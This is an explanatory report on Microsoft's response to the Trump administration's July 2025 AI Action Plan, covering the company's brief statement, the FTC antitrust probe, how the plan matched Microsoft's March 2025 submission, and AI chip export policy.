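# Microsoft's response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025

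## What did the AI Action Plan propose, and what did Microsoft say about it?

*Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, lists what President Trump's administration wanted federal agencies to do to keep the United States ahead in artificial intelligence. Microsoft welcomed the plan in a brief statement by Fred Humphries, its chief lobbyist, who praised its approach to infrastructure and skills. The plan also recommended that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, review investigations begun under President Biden. Microsoft, the target of one of those investigations, declined to comment on this recommendation.

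### Origins and legal force

On 23 January 2025, three days into his second term, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which gave officials 180 days to produce an action plan. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, credits the 23-page plan to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, in his second role as national security adviser. OSTP had first asked the public what the plan should contain, and received more than 10,000 comments, according to the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. Microsoft submitted one in March 2025.

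The plan contains nonbinding policy goals, as the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte told its clients in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025). Its lists of "Recommended Policy Actions" have over 90 items, most of which give a named agency a task. Little changes for a company until the agency acts, and the agency may first have to draft a rule, take comments on it or find the legal authority.

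Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan. Unlike the plan's recommendations, the orders bind federal agencies, within existing law. One speeds up the environmental reviews and other approvals needed to build data centres. Another promotes exports of American AI. The third, on "woke AI", requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan* lists the plan and the orders as separate instruments, so a company that praised the plan did not thereby endorse the orders. The plan also made recommendations on all three subjects, but no order accompanied its FTC recommendation.

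### The main provisions

The White House plan has three pillars: accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. The first pillar begins with deregulation (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, published by the policy database AGORA). The Office of Science and Technology Policy was to ask businesses and the public which federal rules hold AI back, and the president's budget office was to work with agencies to revise or repeal them.

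In the same passage, the AI Action Plan recommends that agencies awarding discretionary AI funding consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit the funding where the state's rules might make it less effective. A state could keep its AI law but risk losing the money, so the proposal stops short of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The plan also says the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation, but it does not specify which laws those are.

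On ideological bias, the plan proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary framework for managing AI risk. It also proposed that the government contract only with those developers of leading language models who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

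The first pillar also covers workers. Education and job-training programmes would treat AI skills as a core objective. The Treasury would clarify that much AI training counts as educational assistance, so that employers could reimburse it tax-free, and a new research hub at the Department of Labor would study AI's effect on jobs. Some less noticed proposals concern cloud companies directly. The White House observed that buyers of large-scale computing must often sign long contracts with "hyperscalers", the few giant cloud providers, which include Microsoft. It proposed to help a financial market for computing power mature, with spot and forward trading as in commodities, so that start-ups and academics could buy smaller amounts. It also wanted the Defense Department to secure priority access to cloud computing in a national emergency.

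The plan's second pillar covers construction and electricity. The White House proposed new "categorical exclusions" for data centres under the National Environmental Policy Act. Agencies may approve projects in these categories without a detailed environmental study, because such projects normally do no significant harm. It also proposed opening federal land to data centres and their power plants, and extending FAST-41, a fast-track process for large infrastructure, to eligible data-centre projects. For the grid, it recommended preventing power plants from closing prematurely, getting more out of existing transmission lines, and connecting "dispatchable" sources, which operators can turn up on demand, as quickly as possible. The plan also mentions advanced geothermal, nuclear fission and fusion. A separate item covers training the electricians and cooling technicians who would build and run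 this infrastructure.

The administration wanted to export American hardware, models, software and applications as full-stack packages to any country willing to join "America's AI alliance". The Commerce Department would invite proposals from groups of companies. The plan's third pillar combines these exports with stricter enforcement of chip export controls, including features that verify a chip's location, and new controls on components for chipmaking machines. The pillar also provides for safety testing, which coverage of the plan as a deregulatory document can obscure. Government evaluators would work with developers to test the most capable models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons.

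### The Humphries statement

Bloomberg quoted two sentences from Humphries, 46 words in all, in a story of 23 July. Insurance Journal reprinted the story as *Trump's AI Plan Urges Lighter Touch by FTC in Win for Microsoft*.

In the first sentence, Humphries called AI "a powerful tool" that "will only help America prosper if we're ready for it". Humphries then credited the plan with supplying that readiness, so the condition works as a reason to support the plan.

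Humphries began the second sentence by saying that Trump's plan "will accelerate infrastructure readiness so AI can be built and used here", which corresponds to the plan's second pillar. Most of that pillar's construction agenda concerns permits and the grid, so Humphries very probably had both in mind, but named neither and did not use the word "energy". "Will accelerate" is also too confident, because the plan would accelerate building only if agencies carried out its recommendations. "Here" limits the statement to building and using AI in the United States, as opposed to selling it abroad.

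In the last clause of its statement, Microsoft said the plan would "help students and workers" with the skills they need "to win in an AI-powered global economy". This matches the training provisions in the plan's first two pillars. It also suited Microsoft's own work at the time, since Brad Smith, the company's president, had introduced Microsoft Elevate, an education and skills initiative, two weeks earlier. The phrase "global economy" is the statement's only reference to the world outside the United States, and it concerns how American workers compete.

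Microsoft's comment includes nothing about exports, state laws, ideological bias, the testing of dangerous capabilities, or deregulation, which the White House had put first. These omissions don't amount to objections. A lobbyist who gives a reporter two sentences picks the safest themes, and jobs, training and building things at home are among the safest in American politics. The reporters may also have trimmed what they received.

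No fuller version of the statement has surfaced. Smith, who usually sets out Microsoft's policy positions in public, did not write about the plan on the company's blog. Smith's posts there include three from the first five months of 2025 with American AI policy or the "AI race" in the title. Smith's next post after the Elevate post of 9 July is dated 4 September and concerns White House commitments on AI training. No LinkedIn post by Smith or comment by Satya Nadella, the chief executive, about the plan has turned up, though a short social media post would be easy to miss.

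In a message on the same day as its September post, Microsoft (2025) thanked Trump and the First Lady for making AI skills a national priority and promised new initiatives for teachers and students. The language was warmer than anything Humphries had said in July, but the message was about AI education, not the plan, so it does not amount to a fuller endorsement of the plan. It does show Microsoft returning to the subject on which it most easily agreed with the administration.

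### How other companies responded

The day after publishing the plan, the White House issued *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan*, a list of about fifty endorsements from companies, trade associations and advocacy groups. Several of Microsoft's peers went further than Humphries, in different directions.

Meta praised the plan more warmly than any other large technology company. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, credited Trump's "strong leadership" and described a fierce competition with China. Unlike Humphries, he mentioned regulation, calling the plan a bold step towards "the right regulatory environment for companies like ours". Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, also welcomed "a supportive regulatory environment", along with the plan's support for open innovation, a long-standing IBM interest.

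Amazon was less enthusiastic. In its short entry, the company says it "supports" but doesn't make clear what, then describes its work with state and federal officials on "consistent standards" for AI. That phrase refers indirectly to the problem of differing state laws, which Humphries did not raise.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote the most detailed response of the group. It welcomed the plan's focus on infrastructure, federal adoption and safety testing, and said many of the recommendations matched its own advice to OSTP. It also hoped for "appropriate attention to catastrophic risks" and strong export controls.

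Microsoft's statement looks restrained beside these. It does not praise the president's leadership, as Meta's did, or express reservations, as Anthropic's did. Unlike Anthropic, Humphries claimed no credit for the plan's contents in the words Bloomberg printed, although Microsoft had also sent OSTP its advice.

Microsoft has no entry in the White House list, but this is weak evidence about its view of the plan. Google and OpenAI are also missing, although the list includes the American Beverage Association and the National Association of Realtors. The White House did not explain how it chose the entries. Humphries had also praised the plan to Bloomberg the day before.

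### The FTC provision and the Microsoft investigation

The recommendation that Microsoft would not comment on is one of the deregulatory items in the first pillar. The White House called for a review of every FTC investigation "commenced under the previous administration", to check that none rested on "theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". A theory of liability is the legal argument for why some conduct breaks the law. The White House also recommended that the FTC seek to modify or set aside final orders, court injunctions and consent decrees (settlements with legal force) from finished cases if they unduly burdened AI innovation.

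The FTC's antitrust investigation of Microsoft was still open. The agency began it in the last months of the Biden administration, after more than a year of informal interviews with competitors and business partners, according to Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024). In March 2025, Fortune (2025) carried another Bloomberg report that the agency was continuing the investigation under Andrew Ferguson, Trump's choice as chair.

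Most of the FTC's questions to Microsoft dealt with software licensing. Customers and rivals complain that rule changes in 2019 made it more expensive or harder to run Windows, Office and other Microsoft products on clouds other than Microsoft's Azure. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reports that about a third of the questions concerned AI. Those questions reflected a suspicion that Microsoft had dropped some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and so removed a potential competitor.

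This mixture limits how much the provision could help Microsoft. The FTC could argue, without mentioning AI, that Microsoft overcharges customers who run Windows on a rival's cloud, and it is hard to see how that argument would burden AI innovation. The provision could more easily be used against the questions about OpenAI, because the alleged harm there comes from an AI investment.

Bloomberg asked two outsiders what the provision meant, and both thought Microsoft stood to gain. John Lopatka, who teaches antitrust law at Penn State University, said it was "bound to benefit Microsoft" and other technology platforms. He read it as an instruction to the FTC not to block mergers or alliances that would fuel AI development, but added that much would depend on how the agency defined "unduly". Lopatka, a former FTC consultant who co-wrote a book on the government's earlier monopoly case against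 Microsoft, had told the investigative news organisation ProPublica that some of the company's recent conduct echoed that case.

Yael Ossowski of the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, also expected the provision to help Microsoft but said that it was "not a blank check". Ossowski still had questions about the bundling of cloud products, data privacy, and rules that favour one AI company over another. The organisation nevertheless liked the provision, and in the White House list Ossowski's colleague James Czerniawski singled it out as "especially encouraging".

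Microsoft declined to comment, which is consistent with the usual caution of a company under investigation. Praise would have looked self-serving and might have irritated the agency investigating the company. Microsoft gave no reason, so this explanation is inferred from its position. The FTC also declined to comment.

So far the provision has not produced the relief Lopatka expected. In early 2026 the FTC sent civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas, to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors. Bloomberg reported in February that the agency wanted evidence on Microsoft's licensing and on how it bundles AI and security software into products such as Windows and Office. The FTC was thus still investigating Microsoft's AI business at least half a year after the plan's release. Either it never carried out the recommended review, or it did and found no reason to stop.

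Feiner (2026) reported further details of the demands in *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target*, an article for the technology news site The Verge. The demands were generally more than 15 pages long, and their stated purpose was to determine whether Microsoft had used unfair methods of competition in cloud computing and software. Microsoft spokesperson Alex Haurek told Feiner that the company was "cooperating fully" and that its practices promote competition. Former FTC chair William Kovacic said such requests usually come in the earlier stages of an investigation.

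Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, although the statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026). A president may now remove FTC commissioners at will, so a White House recommendation to the agency carries much more weight than it did in July 2025. Ferguson was still defending the FTC's role as an antitrust enforcer in September 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*.

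By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the FTC had sued Microsoft or closed the case. A closure might never be announced. Feiner pointed out that the commission's two remaining members, both Republicans, could end the investigation quietly, with no Democratic colleague to object or disclose the decision.

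## How closely did the plan match what Microsoft had asked for?

Microsoft's March 2025 submission was far more detailed than the two sentences Humphries gave Bloomberg in July. The AI Action Plan met most of Microsoft's requests on construction, electricity, data, skills and defence. It did less about requests that needed new laws or money from Congress, and one of its instructions to NIST was hard to reconcile with the company's advice. But many other companies had asked for the same things, so the overlap is weak evidence that Microsoft influenced the plan.

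### The March 2025 submission

On 6 February 2025, OSTP asked the public to suggest "priority actions that should be included in the Plan" by 15 March (Federal Register, 2025). NITRD (2025), the federal programme that coordinates computing research, has posted the responses online, including Microsoft's (Microsoft-AI-RFI-2025.pdf).

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) quote Microsoft's submission at some length in *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper. They read 45 of the responses closely, including Microsoft's, and used a language model to sort the full set by outlook. Microsoft began with its own spending, telling OSTP on the first page that it was "investing over $50 billion in America's AI infrastructure in 2025".

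Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance*, which summarises the filing, reports that Microsoft wanted simpler federal permitting for data centres and energy projects, a stronger electric grid and stronger supply chains. According to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, the company also wanted more of the critical grid components and AI hardware made in the United States. It asked the government to release data it held or had paid for, so that developers could train AI on it, and to lead a national effort to teach AI skills.

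On defence, Microsoft called for the "adoption and use of domestic AI models" by military and intelligence agencies. It pointed to its classified cloud, which lets those agencies run advanced models on secret material. Microsoft sells this service, so it was recommending that the government buy more of it. Amazon made much the same case for its own classified cloud.

The remaining requests concerned trust. Microsoft argued that people would not adopt AI widely unless they trusted both the technology and the organisations using it. It supported better cybersecurity for AI applications and laws against deepfake fraud, in which criminals impersonate people using AI-generated voices or video. It told OSTP that "properly resourcing NIST is vital", because the agency's measurements and standards help customers decide what to adopt. It also backed the CREATE AI Act, a bill to make the National AI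 Research Resource permanent. This pilot programme gives academic researchers computing power, data and models.

Carvão and colleagues class Microsoft, IBM and Intel as "Responsible AI Advocates", companies that favour voluntary safeguards, and contrast them with OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, which pressed harder for speed. They also call Microsoft a "National Security Hawk", and the two language models they compared on the task gave the same result for a comment's outlook only about 85% of the time. Because the labels are rough, the quotations are better evidence of what Microsoft wanted.

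On 8 May 2025 Brad Smith presented the infrastructure requests to the Senate Commerce Committee. Microsoft put its capital spending on AI infrastructure at more than $80 billion for the fiscal year, over half of it in the United States. Reuters' *Microsoft to urge senators to speed permitting for AI* (2025) quotes Smith's complaint that the economy relied on "50-year-old infrastructure" and reports that he would again ask for faster federal permitting and more government data.

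At the hearing, Smith was more specific than the press summaries of the March submission. He said the biggest permitting problem for new electricity infrastructure was "the federal wetlands permit" handled by the Army Corps of Engineers. According to S&P Global, he estimated that this permit could take up to two years, while state and local permits took less than one.

### Requests and results

The comparison below leaves out exports. "Adopted" means that the plan recommended what Microsoft wanted, not that an agency has since done it.

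| Microsoft's request | What the plan recommended | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permitting for data centres and energy projects | New exclusions from environmental review, wider use of FAST-41, a possible nationwide wetlands permit | Adopted |
| A stronger electric grid | Keeping existing plants open, better use of transmission lines, quick connection of dispatchable power | Adopted, with a preference among energy sources |
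| US manufacture of grid components and AI hardware | Support for chip factories, but no similar effort for grid equipment | Partly adopted |
| Government and publicly funded data for AI training | Wider access to federal data and quality standards for scientific datasets | Adopted, mainly for science |
| A national effort on AI skills | AI skills in education and job training, tax-free employer reimbursement | Adopted |
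| More AI in defence and intelligence | Faster military adoption, more classified computing | Adopted |
| Laws against deepfake fraud | Guidance on fake evidence in court | Absent |
| Funding for NIST | New tasks for NIST, with no promise of money | Partly adopted |
| Support for NIST's AI risk framework | Revision of the framework to remove three subjects | Partly contrary |
| The CREATE AI Act | Support for the research resource, no mention of the bill | Partly adopted |
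| Less fragmented regulation | A review of federal rules, funding pressure on states | Partly adopted |

The wetlands permit is one of the closest matches. The plan directed agencies to explore a nationwide permit for data centres under Section 404 of the Clean Water Act, the provision behind the permit Smith complained about. A nationwide permit approves a whole class of projects in advance, so developers don't have to apply for individual permits. But Smith's complaint was about electricity infrastructure, and a permit for data centres would not necessarily cover a power line or a power plant miles from the site.

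The plan's data recommendations moved toward what Microsoft had asked for but were aimed mainly at scientists. The plan recommended secure facilities where researchers could use restricted federal data, and it recommended that federally funded researchers disclose non-sensitive datasets that their AI models had used. A company training a general-purpose model would benefit somewhat, but less than from a broad release of government records.

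Microsoft supplied some of the training it had asked the government to lead. On 4 September 2025, the company offered American college students a free year of Microsoft 365 Personal, including its Copilot assistant, and promised free AI courses on LinkedIn Learning. These offers serve the plan's aim of spreading AI skills and also introduce students to products Microsoft hopes they will later pay for.

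The plan matched Microsoft's request on fraud least closely. The nearest section, "Combat Synthetic Media in the Legal System" (White House, 2025), recommends ways for courts and agencies to deal with evidence that may be fake. Those recommendations would not help to prosecute someone who clones a relative's voice to trick a pensioner out of her savings, which is closer to the kind of case Microsoft had in mind.

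Only Congress can pass a fraud law, increase NIST's budget or enact the CREATE AI Act, so their omission from the plan does not mean that the administration had rejected them. The plan did support the research resource that the CREATE AI Act would make permanent. Still, the president could have asked Congress for any of the three, and the plan did not recommend doing so.

### Electricity and Microsoft's carbon pledge

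The plan promises in its introduction to "reject radical climate dogma", and its grid recommendations favour dispatchable power. Dispatchable sources include gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants, but not wind and solar farms without storage, because their output depends on the weather.

Microsoft promised in 2020 to become "carbon negative" by 2030, meaning it would remove more carbon dioxide from the air than it and its suppliers emit. More gas and coal power on the grid would make that promise harder and more expensive to keep, because data centres generally draw their power from the grid.

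The conflict is only partial. According to S&P Global's *Trump's AI action plan targets power sector reforms* (2025), the plan supports nuclear power and enhanced geothermal, which draws heat from deep rock. Both run around the clock and emit little carbon. Microsoft had already agreed in 2024 to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, for 20 years once its owner restarts it.

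Axios and PYMNTS report that Microsoft asked OSTP for a bigger and better grid, but neither lists low-carbon electricity among its requests or conditions. The plan's language therefore conflicts more with Microsoft's climate promise than with its advice to the White House. Microsoft presumably left climate out because the subject would not have persuaded this administration, but the company has not said so.

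### NIST's risk framework

Carvão and colleagues report that Microsoft cited NIST's AI Risk Management Framework in its submission as a basis for regulation that varies with the risk and the industry. The framework divides the work of finding and reducing harm into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

Microsoft had committed to the framework well before then. In comments to NIST during the Biden administration, it listed the internal policies it had adopted under the "govern" function. Its responsible AI report also organises the company's work under the framework's four functions and describes a central review before each release.

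The plan would cut references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from NIST's framework but leave its four functions in place, so Microsoft could carry on much as before. It would also be free to keep testing for the harms that NIST no longer mentioned.

Even so, the instruction is awkward for a company that lists fairness and inclusiveness among its own AI principles. Microsoft values NIST's work partly because businesses and foreign governments accept it as technical and neutral. If each new administration edits the framework to suit its politics, that reputation will suffer, and a company's use of the framework will do less to reassure its customers. As far as is known, Microsoft has not publicly objected to the edit.

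The plan gave NIST a larger role in other respects. It recommended that NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation publish guidelines that federal agencies could use to evaluate AI systems. Microsoft had asked for a well-funded NIST that leads on measurement. The plan recommended more measurement work but did not include the funding.

### Did Microsoft ask for preemption?

Microsoft probably did not ask the federal government to override state AI laws in its submission. The best evidence is *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a Georgetown University student paper by Rishi Dinesh that compares leading AI companies' comments with the finished plan. Dinesh reports that Microsoft complained that fragmented regulation, including privacy and cybersecurity rules, diverts resources from innovation to compliance, and that it argued for voluntary standards led by industry. But he lists Amazon, Google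 and OpenAI as the companies that asked for state AI laws to be overridden.

Axios reports that Google, IBM and the lobbying group TechNet asked for preemption, and PYMNTS reports that Uber and JPMorgan Chase did too. Neither reports such a request from Microsoft. Carvão and colleagues write that both large and small technology companies "call for federal preemption", but they are generalising about the industry, and none of the passages they quote in support comes from Microsoft.

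The difference matters because fragmented rules can be remedied in other ways. States can copy one another's laws, or Congress can set a minimum standard and let states go further. On the other hand, a company can leave an unpopular request to its trade association. The Business Software Alliance, to which Microsoft belongs, asked OSTP for one "harmonized, flexible, and workable standard", and Carvão and colleagues count it among the groups that favoured preemption. Microsoft's membership does not prove that it agreed with the alliance, though it may have.

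The plan did not go as far as Amazon and Google wanted either. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, points out that it "does not directly call for preemption" of state AI rules. The plan's threat to withhold funding leaves state laws in force, so Dinesh overstates its effect in describing it as "functionally enacting" preemption.

Another recommendation came closer. According to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, the Federal Communications Commission was to examine whether state AI rules interfere with its work under the Communications Act of 1934. If it found that they did, it might try to override them, but a court could well decide that a communications law gives it no such power over AI.

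### Do the matches prove influence?

Dinesh argues that the similarities between the companies' comments and the plan "should not be attributed to coincidence". His legal reason is that the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider the relevant comments they receive. But that duty applies when an agency makes a rule through public notice and comment, and the AI Action Plan was not a rule. OSTP had only asked for ideas, so officials were free to ignore Microsoft's submission.

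The administration had also made some of its choices before the comments arrived. Tech Brew (2025) noted that the administration had already committed to American leadership in AI and to sparing businesses "unnecessarily burdensome requirements". In January 2025, the Biden White House's *AI Assessment. Power and Permitting* (2025) had already recommended speeding up permits for data centres "while protecting our other interests". Smith told the Senate in May that both administrations had worked on the wetlands problem.

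Microsoft's requests also resembled those of other organisations. For *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours faster technological development, extracted 4,784 recommendations from the submissions of 721 organisations. Of these recommendations, 1,129 concern infrastructure. Quicker permits, a larger transmission grid and money for the National AI Research Resource were common requests. Dinesh himself lists six companies that wanted simpler permitting: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

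Shared wording or an unusual detail would be better evidence of borrowing, and Dinesh finds examples. OpenAI had asked for "categorical exclusions" under the National Environmental Policy Act, and the plan proposed them. Meta had asked for a nationwide permit for data centres, and the plan proposed exploring one. Meta made that request in March, two months before Smith raised the wetlands permit in the Senate. If the White House took the idea from a company, Meta is therefore the more likely source. Even these examples are not conclusive. Categorical exclusions, for instance, are long established in environmental law, and IFP found them in many submissions.

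This kind of comparison can easily mislead. Carvão and colleagues quote OpenAI telling OSTP that the country needs both closed models and open ones, which anyone can download and modify. They also quote IBM making a long case for openness. Dinesh, however, says that Meta was the only top AI company that "even discussed this issue", and concludes that it probably had a strong influence on the plan's support for open models. Meta may still have influenced the plan, but Dinesh's reason for thinking so is mistaken.

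Any influence Microsoft had may have come mainly through channels other than public comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of comments on AI rules, found that companies cited less evidence than most other kinds of commenter, and that much of what they did cite came from websites. According to the study, industry's main advantage lies in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

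Dinesh counts 30 AI-related bills and resolutions on which Microsoft lobbied in 2024, the most of the eight companies he examined; Google was next with 22. Microsoft has spent $44.2 million on federal lobbying since 2020, about half of Meta's total. But the bills were matters for Congress, while the plan came from the White House, and the spending total covers lobbying on every subject, not only AI. Showing that Microsoft changed the plan would require drafts, emails or a first-hand account, and none has become public.

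### The electricity bill in 2026

The plan's grid recommendations cover how to get more power but not who should pay for it. By early 2026 the cost had become a political problem. Utilities recover the cost of new plants and lines through their rates, so households can end up paying for equipment needed for a data centre.

In January 2026, Trump wrote on Truth Social that large technology companies must "pay their own way" when they build data centres. He said that Microsoft was "first up" and that his team had been working with the company, which would make "major changes beginning this week". Microsoft published the details on 13 January in *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026). Its first commitment was to keep its data centres from raising local electricity prices. The other four covered water, local jobs, tax revenue, and support for AI training and nonprofits.

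E&E News' *Microsoft vows to shield utility customers from data center costs* reports that, under its electricity commitment, Microsoft will ask utilities and their regulators to charge its data centres enough to cover both the power they use and the equipment added to supply them. The company will also pay for any new generation or better transmission a data centre needs. Regulators have to approve such rates, so Microsoft cannot keep this promise alone. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won't Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) said it was "unclear how Microsoft will achieve its goals".

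Trump presented the pledge as the result of his team's work, while Bloomberg Government described it as an attempt to head off customers' anger. Both accounts can be true. Microsoft needs local consent to build, and angry neighbours can delay a data centre even when federal permits come quickly. It is not known how much the White House pressed the company, or whether Microsoft would have made the same promise without that pressure.

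The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found movement on most of the plan's recommendations, which it counts as 103, but said that delivery in infrastructure and energy was still under way. There is no comparable review of Microsoft's pledge, and no public tally has surfaced of the utilities that have adopted the higher rates or of what Microsoft has paid under them.

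## Did Microsoft and the plan agree on AI exports?

Microsoft's aims on AI exports largely matched those of the AI Action Plan, judging by what the company said before the plan and did after it. Humphries did not mention exports when he praised the plan. In early 2025 Microsoft wanted the government to stop capping chip exports to friendly countries but keep strict security conditions on the data centres receiving them. The plan promoted exports to allies and called for tighter enforcement against China. They differed more over methods, and in late 2025 Microsoft reportedly backed a chip bill that White House officials had played down.

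### How the AI Diffusion Rule worked

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. In *Microsoft urges Trump to loosen AI chip restrictions*, Combs lists 18 close partners in the first tier, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. The rule placed few limits on this tier. The third tier included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Most other countries fell into the second tier, where the rule capped purchases of advanced AI chips.

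The rule counted chips by "total processing performance", a score based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. Under an exception for small orders, each buyer could receive chips totalling up to 26.9 million on this score each year, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far too few for a large data centre. Bigger projects needed a licence or an operator that had gained approved status by meeting security standards.

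An American cloud company with the broadest approval could build in many countries without a separate licence for each shipment. But it had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and at least three-quarters in the United States and other first-tier countries combined. It could place no more than 7% in any one second-tier country.

These limits mattered to Microsoft because it was building AI infrastructure in more than forty countries. Cloud companies put data centres near their customers so that services respond quickly, and they plan them years ahead. A cap could therefore affect where Microsoft built data centres long before the company reached it.

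### Smith's argument against the caps

On 27 February 2025, Brad Smith set out Microsoft's objections to the rule in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, calling it "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector". He began with customers in second-tier countries, among them Switzerland, Poland, India, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. A bank or ministry choosing a cloud provider needs to know that it can buy more computing power later. If an American company cannot promise that, Smith argued, the customer will look elsewhere, most obviously to China.

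Smith also said Microsoft's ability to keep investing $80 billion a year in AI infrastructure, including in the United States, depended in important part on selling services abroad. Caps would reduce those sales, he argued, leaving less money for American projects. They would also hurt American suppliers of ordinary equipment. For example, a $700 million expansion in Poland was to use electrical generators made in Indiana.

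Smith asked Trump to simplify the rule rather than scrap it entirely, by removing the numerical caps and the second tier for friendly countries. He wanted to keep the requirement that chips go to certified, secure data centres, and the strict duties on their operators to stop chips from reaching China and adversaries from using advanced AI services. He also asked for more resources for the Commerce Department to speed up approvals and strengthen enforcement against smuggling. Microsoft can meet the conditions on data centres more easily than a small local operator, so its preferred rule would also have given it a commercial advantage.

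The prediction about China is the least certain part of the argument. In *Winning the AI race*, his Senate testimony of 8 May, Smith compared AI with telecommunications, where Huawei used government subsidies to spread its equipment across the developing world. But Huawei had plenty of equipment to sell, whereas Smith himself described the chips China was offering as "scarce". His answer was that a country will probably keep using the first AI platform it standardises on. On that view, even a small Chinese lead in a new market would matter.

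### The case for tight limits

Supporters of the rule worried that chips sold to friendly countries would end up in China or serve Chinese customers. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls in the Biden Commerce Department, said AI could improve military targeting, logistics and autonomous warfare. He also pointed out that second-tier countries could obtain more chips if they met certain conditions, so the caps were less rigid than Smith's essay suggested.

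GZERO Media's *Did Biden's chip rules go too far?* cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found Chinese firms ordering Nvidia's newest chips through third parties in neighbouring countries. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown's CSET, told GZERO that loosening controls on other countries would probably undermine efforts to stop smuggling to China. But he had doubts about chip controls in general, because they work only if better AI keeps requiring more computing power and cleverer algorithms cannot substitute for that power.

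Anthropic wanted to keep the rule and tighten part of it. In April 2025 it urged the Commerce Department to lower the amount of computing power that buyers in second-tier countries could get without a licence, because smugglers could split a large purchase into many small ones. It also proposed letting those countries buy more chips under agreements between governments if they had secure data centres. Like Microsoft, it asked for more money for enforcement. So the two companies disagreed mainly about whether security conditions would be enough without caps. Microsoft sells computing power around the world, while Anthropic develops models and competes with Chinese laboratories that need the chips.

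The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies would have had to start complying, that it would rescind and replace the rule. The announcement came five days after Smith's testimony, but Nvidia and several foreign governments had also objected, so the timing does not show that Microsoft caused the decision.

The department did not formally repeal the rule at that point, but said in a press release that it would not enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the press release was itself a rule. The Diffusion Rule stayed on the books, unenforced, for another 18 months.

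### The plan's two export aims

The caps had therefore already been abandoned when the White House published the AI Action Plan in July, and the plan did not propose new ones. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, contrasted the Biden administration's reliance on chip restrictions with the new plan's promotion of American AI abroad.

The first aim was to export the full American AI stack. The White House order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), which Trump signed alongside the plan, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an American AI Exports Program. Each group of companies that applied had to include data storage, cloud services and networking in its package. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *AI Plan Seeks to Boost Exports, Strengthen Export Controls* explains that each proposal had to name its target countries and comply with American export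 controls. A place in the programme would not replace an export licence.

The government would help chosen groups close deals. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* quotes the plan's list of agencies, which includes the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation. Both can finance overseas projects, so a foreign buyer might get American credit as well as chips.

The second aim was to keep advanced chips from adversaries. Besides the location checks on chips, Baker McKenzie's *What the New White House AI Action Plan and Executive Order Mean* lists proposals to monitor more closely how buyers in high-risk regions use them and to work with allies to prevent diversion through third countries. The United States could put pressure on allies that did not adopt similar controls. AI Law Wiki reports that the plan would use secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule,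 which extends American controls to some goods made abroad with American technology.

Microsoft had supported the first aim before the plan existed. In his May testimony, Smith made exporting AI to "allies and friends" one of three national priorities and asked for both export controls and "trade support". But the company may not have needed the programme. *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, names Microsoft among the American firms that already had major full-stack deployments abroad through ordinary commercial channels. ITIF warned the government not to make the programme a gatekeeper for such deals. A smaller company without its own cloud or foreign sales offices would gain more from federal help.

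The second aim fits Smith's request for stronger enforcement and secure data centres, but his essay and testimony do not ask for location checks on chips or tariffs on allies. Tariffs would fit badly with his warning that countries will use American AI only if they trust its suppliers and expect uninterrupted access. Microsoft has not publicly criticised this part of the plan, so the conflict is an inference from Smith's earlier argument.

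### The export programme and the UAE licences

The International Trade Administration (2025), part of the Commerce Department, asked for public comments on the export programme in October 2025, with a call for proposals to follow. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* says the commerce secretary would judge the proposals in consultation with the departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office.

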